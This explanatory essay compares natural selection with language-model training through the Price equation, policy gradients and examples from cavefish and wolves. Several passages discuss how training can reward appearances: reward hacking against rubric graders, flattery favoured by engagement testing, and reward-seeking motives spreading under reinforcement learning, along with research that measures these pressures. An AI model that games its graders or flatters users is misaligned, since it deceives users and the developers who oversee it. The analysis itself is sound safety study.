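# Natural selection and AI training as selection processes: real consequences, perceived results and uneven competence

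## The two processes and the argument that compares them

Natural selection and AI training both produce competence that nobody designed piece by piece. In natural selection, heritable variants that leave more descendants than others become more common in a population. In AI training, a program repeatedly adjusts a neural network so that its output earns a better score. The comparison can be used to explain why today's language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are very strong in mathematics and programming but weaker where nobody can easily check the result. The proposed explanation is that natural selection depends on what really happened, while training depends on what a scoring process registered.

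### One generation of natural selection

In an example of Darwin's, some wolves in a population have longer legs than others, and pups tend to resemble their parents. Prey is scarce, so many wolves starve before they breed. The long-legged ones run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. They raise more pups, most of them long-legged too, so long legs are more common in the next generation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* recounts that Darwin held that a great many such rounds could turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye.

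In 1978 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three principles. Individuals of a species differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Suppose 20 wolves out of 100 have long legs and leave three surviving offspring each, while the others leave two each. If we ignore mates, the next generation has 60 long-legged wolves among 220, or 27 per cent. After another generation at the same rates, the share is 36 per cent.

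Fitness is the number of descendants a variant leaves, or is expected to leave, relative to others. In the example, it is three against two. Fitness also depends on how quickly a variant reproduces. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out that a variant that breeds twice as fast can spread without having more offspring per parent.

A wolf catches the deer or goes hungry, and the number of its pups that survive depends on that. The catch is a real consequence, meaning an effect in the world that determines which variants persist without anyone judging them.

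### The making of a language model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The parameters start out random, so its first predictions are useless.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of human text and other data. A program compares the network's prediction at each position with the token that really came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, writes the quantity to be raised as

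$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text of $T$ tokens, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ gave to that token. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the texts in the training data. Confident mistakes lower the sum sharply. A true next token that the network gave a probability of one half adds about −0.7, while one it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds about −4.6.

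In gradient training, the program works out after each batch of text which way to adjust each of the network's parameters to improve a score slightly, then adjusts them all at once. In prediction, researchers usually flip the score's sign, so that training lowers it, and call it the loss. In reinforcement learning, they call the score the reward.

Pretraining takes up most of the training time. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model's training data contain more than ten trillion tokens of text. The data include web pages, reference works, source code, text generated by OpenAI's earlier models, and examples of knowledge work that experienced professionals helped create. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues give a fuller account in *Olmo 3* (2025), because they released the data and code for every stage of their much smaller models. Training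 their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors, with about 47 days spent on pretraining and its extensions and about nine on everything after.

A freshly pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook for engineers, divides the later stages by what the model learns from:

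- **Examples.** In supervised fine-tuning the model goes on predicting tokens, but the texts are now model answers to instructions. Verma's summary is that this stage teaches form.
- **A learned judge.** People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A cheaper relative, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model from the pairs without a separate reward model.
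- **A program.** A unit test runs the code that the model wrote, or a script compares its final answer with the known one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

People still do some of the judging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers, engaged through data-work platforms, who help improve its models through preference selection and other tasks. Training against programs is newer. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes a review of 2025 in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described such training as the year's major new stage.

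In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts and training makes the better-scored ones more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 models, divides the version that checks attempts with a program into two computing jobs: a generator that produces attempts and a trainer that computes the parameter updates. Suppose the generator writes eight solutions to an equation and a script finds that three end in the right answer. The trainer then adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write solutions like those three and less likely to write ones like the other five. Olmo's developers removed problems that the model already solved too reliably, because it had too little to learn from them.

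Developers combine these methods in different ways. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese series of models, the developers first trained a separate expert model for each of several domains, including mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each expert went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, with reward models fitted to its domain's criteria for success. A single model then learned to imitate all the experts. The single system that people use can thus be the product of several scoring schemes.

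### Scores, graders and true value

The grader is whatever scores an attempt, whether a person, a model, a test suite or a proof checker. The term is close to industry usage; OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra refers to "our grading during reinforcement learning". The perceived result is what the grader registers about an attempt. The true value of an attempt is how well it actually serves its intended purpose, whether or not anyone can measure that.

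A model might summarise a patient's file but leave out a drug allergy. A rater who reads only the summary might find it clear and complete and give it nine out of ten. The training update depends on that score, which is the perceived result, even though the summary's true value is poor.

A task is checkable, or verifiable, when a program can judge attempts at it right or wrong with little computation and almost no error. The developers of Mellum 2, another language model, restricted their reinforcement learning to such tasks. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program could unambiguously check the response to every prompt in that stage, so they did not need a separate reward model, whose noise might have obscured the useful part of the signal.

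Many tasks don't allow this. For medical advice, for example, developers may write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for each prompt, and have a model grade the answers against it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a remaining difficulty in which training pushes the model to pass the rubric as the training-time grader applies it, even though the rubric only approximates what its writers wanted. The written criteria can differ from their purpose, and a particular grader can also interpret them differently from what they say.

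### Karpathy's contrast

In *The space of minds* (November 2025), Karpathy compared the pressures that formed animals with those that form language models. He argues more broadly that animal intelligence, the only kind people had known, is one small region in a wide space of possible minds, and that language models come from elsewhere in that space.

Karpathy describes animals as having a body that must keep itself alive in a dangerous world, strong drives for power, status and reproduction, and a great deal of capacity devoted to reading other animals. He describes three different pressures on language models. Most of their training signal comes from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then adds a tendency to guess what the task is and collect its reward. Finally, companies test versions of a model on large numbers of users and keep those that bring people back each day, which Karpathy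 links to flattery. He summarizes this as a change from survival of the tribe in the jungle to "solve the problem / get the upvote", and calls the force behind it commercial evolution.

The same essay tries to explain uneven ability. It argues that animals face many tasks and many opponents, and that because "failing at any task means death", they are pushed towards general competence. A language model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" faces no comparable penalty. This argument concerns how many things a process tests and how severely it punishes failure, so it could hold even if every score a model received were accurate.

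A companion essay by Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, supplies the other half of the thought, that tasks with an automatic check improve fastest.

### The argument in four premises

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes up an account by the philosopher Nicholas Shea that gives a reason to treat the two processes as members of one family. Shea counts natural selection and learning from feedback among the "stabilising processes", which tend to make certain outcomes recur. The outcomes that a process has stabilised count as successes, which gives a non-arbitrary way to distinguish them from accidents. For instance, dispositions to find food persist in a population because animals without them leave fewer young. If success is defined this way for both processes, one can ask what it consisted in for each, and the argument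 begins from the different answers. Karpathy does not lay out the argument in steps, but it can be put together from the material above as follows.

1. Natural selection keeps what actually worked. Variants spread or vanish through real consequences.
2. Training keeps what a grader scored as having worked. Behaviour becomes more or less likely through perceived results.
3. Where scoring is exact, the two coincide. If a grader passes all and only the correct proofs, then keeping what passed is keeping what worked.
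4. Models are strongest where scoring is exact, above all in mathematics and programming.

*Conclusion:* the source of the score explains why the abilities of language models are so uneven.

If premises 2 and 3 are true, we should expect training to build real competence on checkable tasks and something less reliable elsewhere. According to premise 4, this is what happens. The step from there to "explains" in the conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, not a deduction, so it also depends on how well rival explanations do.

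The other three premises would support the conclusion without Premise 1. Premise 1 adds natural selection as a contrast case, a process in which selection depends on real consequences throughout and whose products supposedly lack the same kind of unevenness. The comparison can be part of the explanation, and not just an illustration, only if that contrast is fair.

The contrast between wolves and language models involves two differences. The first is the source of the score, which is an outcome in the world for wolves and often a judgement for language models. The second is the kind of update. Natural selection changes the make-up of a population because some members leave more offspring than others, whereas gradient training alters every parameter of a single network in a direction calculated from the score. If the wolf turns out to be more evenly competent, either difference might be responsible.

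Karpathy's essay lists the learning algorithm and the objective as separate differences between animals and language models, and ranks the objective as the more important. The two are easier to conflate in conversation. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes an interview from a month earlier in which Karpathy said that "we're not doing training by evolution" and named imitation of humans as the alternative. This comparison mixes the two differences, because evolution is both a way of updating and a source of scores, while imitation specifies only where the standard comes from.

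Scott Alexander sees a related confusion in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He describes the human brain as the product of two nested loops. The outer loop, evolution, shaped a genome that is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so the genome supplies ways of learning instead. The inner loop is that learning, much of which, on the theory he favours, consists of predicting the next sensation. For AI, he treats the companies and their pursuit of profit as the outer loop and next-token prediction as the inner one. On this account, comparing natural selection with gradient training matches the outer loop of one system with the inner loop of the other. Alexander admits that his own analogy does something similar, but he keeps it because it is easier to teach.

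The two variables can combine in any way, as a few simple cases show.

| | Outcome in the world | Exact check | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection among variants** | Wolves that catch more prey leave more pups | A program copies and varies only the candidates that pass a test | A breeder picks which dogs will mate |
| **Gradient steps on one network** | A pricing network learns from the sales that follow | A language model learns from whether its code passes the tests | A language model learns from which answers raters preferred |

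The argument's first two premises compare the top left cell of this table with the bottom right, which differ in both the source of the score and the kind of update. The effect of the source can be isolated only by comparing cells within a row, and the effect of the kind of update only by comparing cells within a column. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) provides an example of a comparison within the top row, where the filtering stays the same and only its standard changes. It models the filter that determines which pieces of text reach the public record, and notes that the filter can rest on explicit tests of success in code and proof, whereas in open-ended prose it may rest on social or editorial taste.

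The training of *DeepSeek-V4* comes close to such a comparison along the bottom row, because its experts went through the same kind of reinforcement learning under different criteria of success. The comparison is still not clean, because a mathematics expert and an instruction-following expert differ in subject and training data as well as in grader.

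## How a score changes a population or a network

A wolf's number of surviving pups and a language model's reward are both scores that affect which variants become more common. For a trait that is either present or absent, the change in how common it is depends in both cases on the covariance between the score and the trait. The other factors differ, and one of them makes it much harder to train a rare behaviour than to spread a rare gene.

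### The Price equation

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let $z$ be a parent's trait value, such as its leg length, and $w$ its number of offspring. A bar marks an average over all parents. Then

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

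The covariance $\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)$ is the average of $wz$ minus the product of the averages of $w$ and $z$. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Dividing by $\bar w$ means that only relative success counts, so the trait would spread no faster if every parent left twice as many offspring.

The term with $\Delta z$ covers transmission. $\Delta z$ is the average trait of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own trait, and $\operatorname{E}$ is an average over parents. Multiplying by $w$ gives more weight to parents with more offspring. The term is zero if offspring match their parents on average at every family size.

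Suppose half of a population carries a trait ($z=1$) and half does not ($z=0$). Carriers leave three offspring each and the others leave two, so $\bar w = 2.5$. The average of $wz$ is 1.5, because $wz$ is 3 for carriers and 0 for the others. Subtracting $2.5 \times 0.5 = 1.25$ gives a covariance of 0.25, and dividing that by 2.5 gives 0.1, so the trait rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Counting the offspring gives the same result, since three of every five have a carrier for a parent.

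If one in ten of the carriers' offspring lacks the trait, $\Delta z$ for carriers is −0.1. The transmission term is then $0.5 \times 3 \times (-0.1) / 2.5 = -0.06$, and the trait reaches only 54 per cent.

When a share $p$ of the population carries the trait, the covariance works out as $p(1-p)(w_1-w_0)$, where $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the offspring numbers of carriers and non-carriers. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the trait's variance. It is largest when half the population carries the trait and zero when everybody or nobody does, because selection needs differences to act on. If births and deaths happen continuously and the two types grow at rates $f_1$ and $f_0$, the share changes as

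$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(f_1-f_0)$$

Biologists call this the replicator equation for two types. The pattern is easier to see in the odds, the number of carriers per non-carrier. In the example with three and two offspring, the odds rise by half every generation, so a trait that starts with one carrier in a thousand needs about 17 generations to reach half the population.

### The gradient for a single behaviour

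Consider a language model that sometimes checks its answer before giving it. On a certain kind of problem it does so with probability $p$. Its attempts earn an average reward of $r_1$ when it checks and $r_0$ when it doesn't, so its overall average is

$$J = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0$$

Networks compute unbounded numbers and convert them into probabilities, so the natural quantity to adjust is the log-odds of a probability $p$, $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The log-odds are 0 when $p$ is 50 per cent, −4.6 when it is 1 per cent and +4.6 when it is 99 per cent. Suppose $\theta$ is the only adjustable parameter.

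The gradient is the rate at which $J$ changes as $\theta$ changes. Raising $p$ changes the average reward at the rate $r_1-r_0$, and raising $\theta$ changes $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(r_1-r_0) = \operatorname{Cov}(r,a)$$

where $a$ is 1 for an attempt with the check and 0 for one without. To confirm the covariance, take the average of $ra$, which is $p\,r_1$, and subtract the product of the averages, $p\,[p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_0]$. With $p$ at one half and rewards of three and two, the result is 0.25, as it was for the population.

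A training program starts without the values of $r_1$ and $r_0$, so it estimates the gradient by drawing attempts, multiplying each reward by $a-p$ and averaging. Researchers call this a policy gradient, because "policy" is their word for the probabilities with which a system chooses its actions. Suppose $p$ is one quarter and the model makes eight attempts, each earning 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. It checks twice and is right both times. It skips the check six times and is right in three. The estimate is $(2 \times 0.75 - 3 \times 0.25)/8$, or about 0.094, so the program raises $\theta$. The three correct attempts without a check lower the estimate, but there are too few of them to make it negative.

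The gradient gives the change in $\theta$, and converting that into a change in $p$ brings in the factor $p(1-p)$ a second time. With small steps, and a suitable unit of time, ordinary gradient training follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \left[p(1-p)\right]^2 (r_1-r_0)$$

A variant called the natural gradient removes the extra factor. The program divides the gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to a change in the parameter. Here the Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, so $\theta$ changes at the rate $r_1-r_0$. As a result, $p$ changes at the rate $p(1-p)(r_1-r_0)$, which is the replicator equation with reward in place of growth rate.

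The extra factor has a large effect on rare behaviours. The table gives the time each rule needs to bring a behaviour up to 50 per cent when showing it earns one more unit of reward than not showing it. The learning rate sets the unit of time, so the useful comparison is down each column.

| Starting rate | Natural gradient (replicator equation) | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 13 |
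| 1% | 4.6 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,013 |

Starting ten times rarer adds about 2.3 units of time under the replicator equation, but multiplies the time by eight to ten under the ordinary gradient. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* lists "rich-get-richer dynamics" among the ways a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the result, and the squared factor is one simple way such an effect can arise.

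Imitation, by contrast, gives a large gradient even when a behaviour is rare. If the training text always shows the behaviour, training raises $\ln p$, whose gradient on the log-odds is $1-p$. For a behaviour with a probability of 0.1 per cent, that is 0.999, about a thousand times the reinforcement learning gradient. This gives developers a good reason to show a model examples of a useful behaviour before rewarding it.

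Real networks are more complicated than the one-parameter case, so the times in the table are unlikely to hold exactly. Many behaviours depend on the same parameters, and common training programs rescale each parameter's step according to its recent gradients.

### How much the shared mathematics proves

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the comparison from one behaviour to any number of traits or parameters. He starts from the Price equation and rewrites it as

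$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol\xi$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is a list of average trait values or, in a single network, the list of parameters. The force $\mathbf{f}$ is the slope of performance with respect to each of them. The metric $\mathbf{M}$ is a matrix that rescales the force, so the same slope can produce a larger change in one direction than in another. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ is change from other sources, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and $\boldsymbol\xi$ is noise.

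In a population, $\mathbf{M}$ is the covariance matrix of the traits and $\mathbf{f}$ comes from a regression of relative fitness on them. In the earlier example, carriers have a relative fitness of 1.2 and the others 0.8, so the slope is 0.4. The variance is 0.25, and the product is 0.1, as before. A population without genetic variation in some direction cannot move in that direction, however useful the move would be.

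Frank gets from a population to a single network by letting the variants cluster ever more tightly around their average. The regression slopes then become ordinary derivatives, and another measure of geometry has to replace the covariance matrix. Newton's method, a classical procedure for finding the maximum of a function, takes that measure from the function's curvature. Plain gradient descent uses the same metric everywhere. Adam, a popular training algorithm, estimates a separate scale for each parameter from the history of its gradients and adds momentum.

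This puts natural selection and gradient training in one family, but the conditions for belonging to it are loose. Frank calls the law, as first derived, "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". No observation could refute it, so it cannot support a prediction that language models will resemble animals. It is useful for showing where two processes differ. For instance, both columns of the table above have the same force, $r_1-r_0$. When written as rules for changing $p$, they differ only in the metric, which is $p(1-p)$ in one and $p^2(1-p)^2$ in the other.

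A mechanism offers a more demanding comparison. Imagine a lineage with one living parent, whose genome is a list of continuous numbers $g$. A fixed function $V(g)$ gives the genome's suitability to its environment. The parent produces a slightly altered copy, $g+\delta$, and one of the two becomes the next parent, with the more suitable one more likely to win. For a tiny mutation, the copy's chance of winning is about $\tfrac12 + k\,\nabla V\cdot\delta$, where $k$ is a positive constant and $\nabla V$ is the gradient of $V$. If mutations are equally likely in every direction, the contribution of the one half cancels out, and the average step is

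$$\operatorname{E}[\Delta g] \approx k\,\sigma^2\,\nabla V(g)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the mutations along each direction. On average, mutation and selection take a gradient step without anyone calculating a gradient.

The derivation assumes a fixed $V$, a genome of continuous numbers and constant length, symmetric and vanishingly small mutations, at most one mutant at a time, and no exchange of genes. Real populations don't fully satisfy any of these conditions. DNA is discrete, several mutations spread at once, and how well a genome does depends on rivals that are also evolving. Sexual reproduction violates the last condition by mixing genes. But if genes mix thoroughly through the whole population and $V$ stays fixed, many tiny mutations can spread at once and the average change still follows the gradient.

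Even where the conditions hold, selection and gradient training agree only in the average direction of their steps. In stochastic gradient descent, the standard form of gradient training, the noise comes from using a random batch of examples at each step. Suppose two parameters have no effect on the average score, but every batch favours either raising both or lowering both. Stochastic gradient descent will then move them up and down together. In the mutation model they drift independently, because the random part of each step doesn't depend on the examples. The two processes also differ when steps are larger, because selection tests a mutant at its new position and so responds to curvature that a gradient measured at the old position misses.

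The agreement in direction is also less surprising than it looks. Everything in the set-up is symmetric except $V$, so for tiny steps the gradient is the only direction the average could take. Almost any local search would show the same agreement. The result justifies some comparison between the two processes, but it doesn't justify inferring that language models share a particular feature of animals.

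In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, the computer scientist Rudy Arthur (2026) proposes three conditions for a wider class of processes that need neither a population nor reproduction: the features of a system vary at random, some states last longer than others, and the persistence of each state resembles that of the states just before it. His main illustration is a single combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about $10^{25}$ years to hit a given phrase. If each correct letter stays in place, the search takes about ten minutes.

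Arthur counts stochastic gradient descent as cumulative selection because the random batches supply variation, the parameters change more slowly near a good solution, and small steps keep each state close to the last. He grants that the gradient biases the variation, but answers that breeders bias variation in domestic animals too. However, a program that computed the gradient from all the training data at every step could still train a network, even though it would have no random batches and so would fail his first condition, variation. The randomness in gradient training is mostly a by-product of saving computation, whereas in the lock it is the only source of new combinations.

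### Selection among a model's behaviours

Reinforcement learning fits the language of selection better than pretraining does because it selects among varied attempts, but selection doesn't always create something new. Arthur excludes sieves from cumulative selection because a sieve sorts a fixed collection and adds nothing to it. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, found that training was fairly close to a sieve. It selected among strategies already in the pretraining data and could route different problems to different strategies. Getting better at carrying out a strategy was sometimes only a secondary source of the gains.

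*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on a forum for AI safety research, applies similar reasoning to motives. It treats a motive as a summary of how a system's behaviour depends on its inputs, without assuming that the network contains a separate part for wanting things. In this account, the patterns of thought that a trained model ends up with depend on how likely each pattern was before selection began and how much it leads to behaviour that causes training to reinforce it.

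The replicator equation makes the combination exact for a single pattern. If the difference in reward stays constant, then after a time $t$

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + (r_1-r_0)\,t$$

This has the form of Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The starting log-odds are the prior, and the accumulated difference in reward takes the place of the evidence. If a motive to help the user and a motive to earn reward lead to the same behaviour throughout training, then $r_1=r_0$ and the second term is zero. The balance between the two motives then stays at the prior, however long training on those tasks continues.

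*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reinforcement learning should favour reward-seeking reasoning, in which a model thinks about how to obtain reward, over behaviour that earns reward without such thinking. In the toy model, reward-seeking is more likely to win when the training tasks are more diverse, and with enough diversity it can win even from a very low starting probability. When starting probability and task diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line. A general habit is reinforced by every kind of task, provided that what the model learns in one carries over to the others, while a specialised trick is reinforced only by the kind it suits. The paper also considers how quickly each motive can improve the reward it earns, because a motive that starts out ineffective may still spread if it leads the model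 to discover better strategies.

These are models of what would happen under stated assumptions, and the behavioral selection model omits processes that may matter. A curator noted that the essay does not cover reflection, in which a capable system examines and perhaps revises its own motives. Another reader asked how to apply the model to systems that keep learning after release, since it relies on a clear line between training and use.

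Measurements could settle some of this. On 3 December 2026, researchers from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it across different reinforcement learning set-ups and models. They want to find the pressures behind misaligned traits (tendencies that conflict with what developers intend) so that developers can change those pressures. They write that qualitative arguments have dominated the discussion until now.

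The one-parameter case shows why a decomposition is useful. Flattery can have a positive covariance with reward because it raised the reward itself, or because it occurs in the same answers as something else that did, such as clear formatting. In a real network, flattery could even spread without covarying with reward, because training on other prompts changes parameters that flattery also depends on. Developers who penalise flattery without knowing which of these happened may leave its cause in place.

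### Differences the equations leave out

Mutations arise whether or not they would help, but a training program calculates the direction of each step. This calculation helps more as the number of parameters grows. In a space of $n$ dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of $1/\sqrt n$ along the gradient. For a network with a billion parameters, a small random step therefore changes the score by roughly one thirty-thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the random steps make the score worse. Trial and error can still work on large networks, as evolution strategies for language models show, but it has to average over many trials.

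Reinforcement learning is less directed than this suggests. The program calculates how to make a given attempt more likely, but the attempts come from random sampling. If a model never tries a certain kind of proof, no grader can reward that kind of proof. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about motives, since exploration determines which ones the reward function can evaluate. The sampling is still far better informed than mutation, because the model draws its attempts from what it learned in pretraining.

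The letter $p$ also has different meanings in the two cases. For wolves it is the share of animals with a trait, and for a model it is the probability that one network behaves in a certain way. In *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, a general treatment of replicator equations, Farzulla (2026) warns against switching between such interpretations without saying so, since a distribution over many units at one date is not the history of a single unit. A population can keep two types indefinitely if each does better when it is rare. This keeps the sexes near equal numbers in many animals, because a newborn male has better mating prospects when males are scarce. With fixed rewards, the probability of the single behaviour above has no such balance and moves towards 0 or 1. A network can still keep several strategies by using them on different problems, as *Select and Improve* found, but they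 all depend on one set of parameters, so an update that helps one can damage another.

Natural selection and gradient training also differ in how they credit each part for a result. Selection acts on whole organisms. If a wolf with fast legs and poor hearing raises pups, it can pass on both traits. Over many generations, sexual reproduction shuffles genes into new combinations, so a gene's frequency gradually comes to reflect its average effect. Gradient training gets finer information at every step because the program computes a separate derivative for each parameter.

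That precision applies to the parameters and not necessarily to the steps of an attempt. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, one reward covers a whole answer:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \operatorname{E}\left[\, r \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \right]$$

The sum runs over the tokens $x_t$ that the model wrote, and the same $r$ multiplies every term. If a solution contains a mistake but reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the mistake along with the good steps. Only comparing many attempts separates the two, much as reshuffling genes over many generations separates those for fast legs from those for poor hearing.

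None of these equations has a term for the origin of the score. In the Price equation, $w$ is the number of offspring a parent left, so it cannot be wrong. The counts are still three and two whether the carriers caught more deer or a breeder liked their coats and fed them better. Farzulla notes that calling every cause of persistence "fitness" after observing what survived makes the explanation circular. To explain why carriers left more offspring, a biologist has to study the hunting or what the breeder did. In the policy gradient, $r$ is whatever number the grader supplied, including any error, so a 1 from a proof checker and a 1 from a tired rater produce the same update.

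## What natural selection rewards, and when it rewards appearances

According to the first premise, natural selection keeps what actually worked. An offspring count can't be wrong in the way a rater's score can, but this accuracy is partly trivial, because a litter of pups has no purpose that the count could measure wrongly. The count also measures hunting, eyesight or intelligence only to the extent that those abilities matter to having descendants.

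### An exact count and a noisy signal

Accidents can make variants more or less common regardless of their merits, and biologists call this change genetic drift. For example, a fast wolf can die in a rockfall before it breeds, or a slow one can find a carcass in a hard winter.

Drift matters most when a variant is new. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, put the chance that a mildly useful mutation vanishes in its very first generation at about 37 per cent. To find its chance of lasting, suppose it arises in one member of a large population of constant size. The carrier's number of offspring $X$ averages $1+s$, where everyone else averages 1, and has variance $\rho^2$. Let $\phi$ be the probability that the carrier's line survives. The line dies out only if the line of every one of the offspring dies out, so

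$$1-\phi = \operatorname{E}\left[(1-\phi)^X\right] \approx 1-(1+s)\,\phi+\tfrac12\rho^2\phi^2$$

which gives $\phi \approx 2s/\rho^2$. This is the rule of thumb that *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* traces to the founders of population genetics. With a variance of one, a mutation that adds 1 per cent to its carriers' offspring has a 2 per cent chance of taking over. The other 98 times in 100, a real improvement disappears through bad luck. If a few individuals produce most of the young, the variance is higher and the odds are worse.

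Small populations also keep harmful mutations. In an idealised population of 1,000, a mutation that reduces its carriers' number of offspring by 1 per cent has almost no chance of spreading to the whole population (about 4 in 100 billion, by the standard formula). In a population of 50, its chance is 1.2 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for a mutation that increases offspring by the same amount.

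Field data suggest that the signal is weak in the wild too. Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals*, analysed the lifetime number of offspring of almost 250,000 birds and mammals. Averaged over 19 populations, heritable differences accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation. The rest includes the effects of good and bad years and differences between mothers, as well as luck. But Snyder and Ellner (2018), in *Pluck or Luck*, found that luck usually dominates lifetime reproduction even when individuals differ substantially in their prospects.

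A weak signal can still drive fast change because it adds up over many lives. In half the populations that Bonnet and colleagues studied, selection by itself would have raised the average number of offspring by at least 10 per cent per generation. None of the populations grew as this implies, so mutation, immigration or a worsening environment must have cancelled the gains.

A wolf's count of offspring is also complete only at its death, when it combines the effects of every hunt, fight and illness into one number. Hernández, Ellner and colleagues (2024), in *The natural history of luck*, modelled how offspring accumulate over a lifetime in 80 animal and 160 plant species. In their models, individuals of the same size or age have the same chances, yet some end up with far more offspring than others, overwhelmingly because of luck in staying alive.

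### Abilities that selection removes or ignores

Selection by real consequences can also remove competence. Hundreds and probably thousands of animal lineages have lost their eyes and pigment in dark caves, according to Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*. They cite an estimate that evolution reduces or removes traits about ten times as often as it elaborates them.

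Biologists disagree about why cavefish lost their eyes. One explanation is that mutations that damage eyes are harmless in the dark, so they accumulate by chance. Another is that blindness is an advantage, partly because it saves energy. *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* reports that vision uses 15 per cent of resting metabolism in a one-gram sighted fish and 5 per cent in an 8.5-gram one. Some of the genes that reduce the eyes may also improve other senses. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* argues that blindness is hard to explain by chance alone, because sighted fish keep arriving in many caves and should keep it from becoming universal.

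Saving energy can't fully explain why cave fish lost their eyes either. Some blind cave fish in South America generate electric fields, which can use up to a quarter of their energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* infers that food is not scarce for these fish and that their eyes probably disappeared through neutral change. Culver and colleagues think that both selection and neutral change contribute, and complain that most tests look for only one of them.

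Similar losses occur when an ability no longer gives a net benefit. Tapeworms, which live surrounded by their host's digested food, have no gut. Our own ancestors lost the ability to make vitamin C, which did them little harm as long as they ate fruit. Tens of millions of years later, sailors on long voyages died of scurvy because their food lacked the vitamin and their bodies could not make it.

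Selection also weakens with age. A mutation that kills its carriers after they have had 95 per cent of their offspring can reduce their reproduction by at most 5 per cent, whereas one that kills newborns prevents it entirely. Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, usually appears in middle age, when many carriers already have children. Selection weakens less with age in species whose older members help to raise grandchildren.

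### Karpathy's claim about failure

Karpathy's statement that animals become generally competent because "failing at any task means death" is false if taken literally. Around 1960 the biologist David Mech watched wolves hunt moose on Isle Royale in Lake Superior, and the wolves killed fewer than one in ten of the moose they tested. A wolf survives most of its failures. It also never attempts most tasks, such as climbing trees, and being unable to do them doesn't kill it.

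When an animal needs several abilities to survive, natural selection most strongly favors improvements to the weakest one. Suppose an animal must both find food and avoid predators to survive a season, and succeeds with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Its chance of surviving is the product, 0.27. Raising the weaker ability by 0.1 increases that chance to 0.36, while raising the stronger one by 0.1 increases it only to 0.30. If a training program instead averages a model's success over unrelated tasks, either improvement raises the average by the same amount.

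This is a reason to expect even competence, but only across the tasks that survival depended on. On other tasks, evolved abilities are very uneven. People recognise a face in a fraction of a second but struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, although the arithmetic needs far less computation. An animal looks generally competent partly because we watch it doing what its ancestors had to do. People choose language models' tasks for other reasons, so the models' gaps are easier to notice.

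### Selection through another animal's senses

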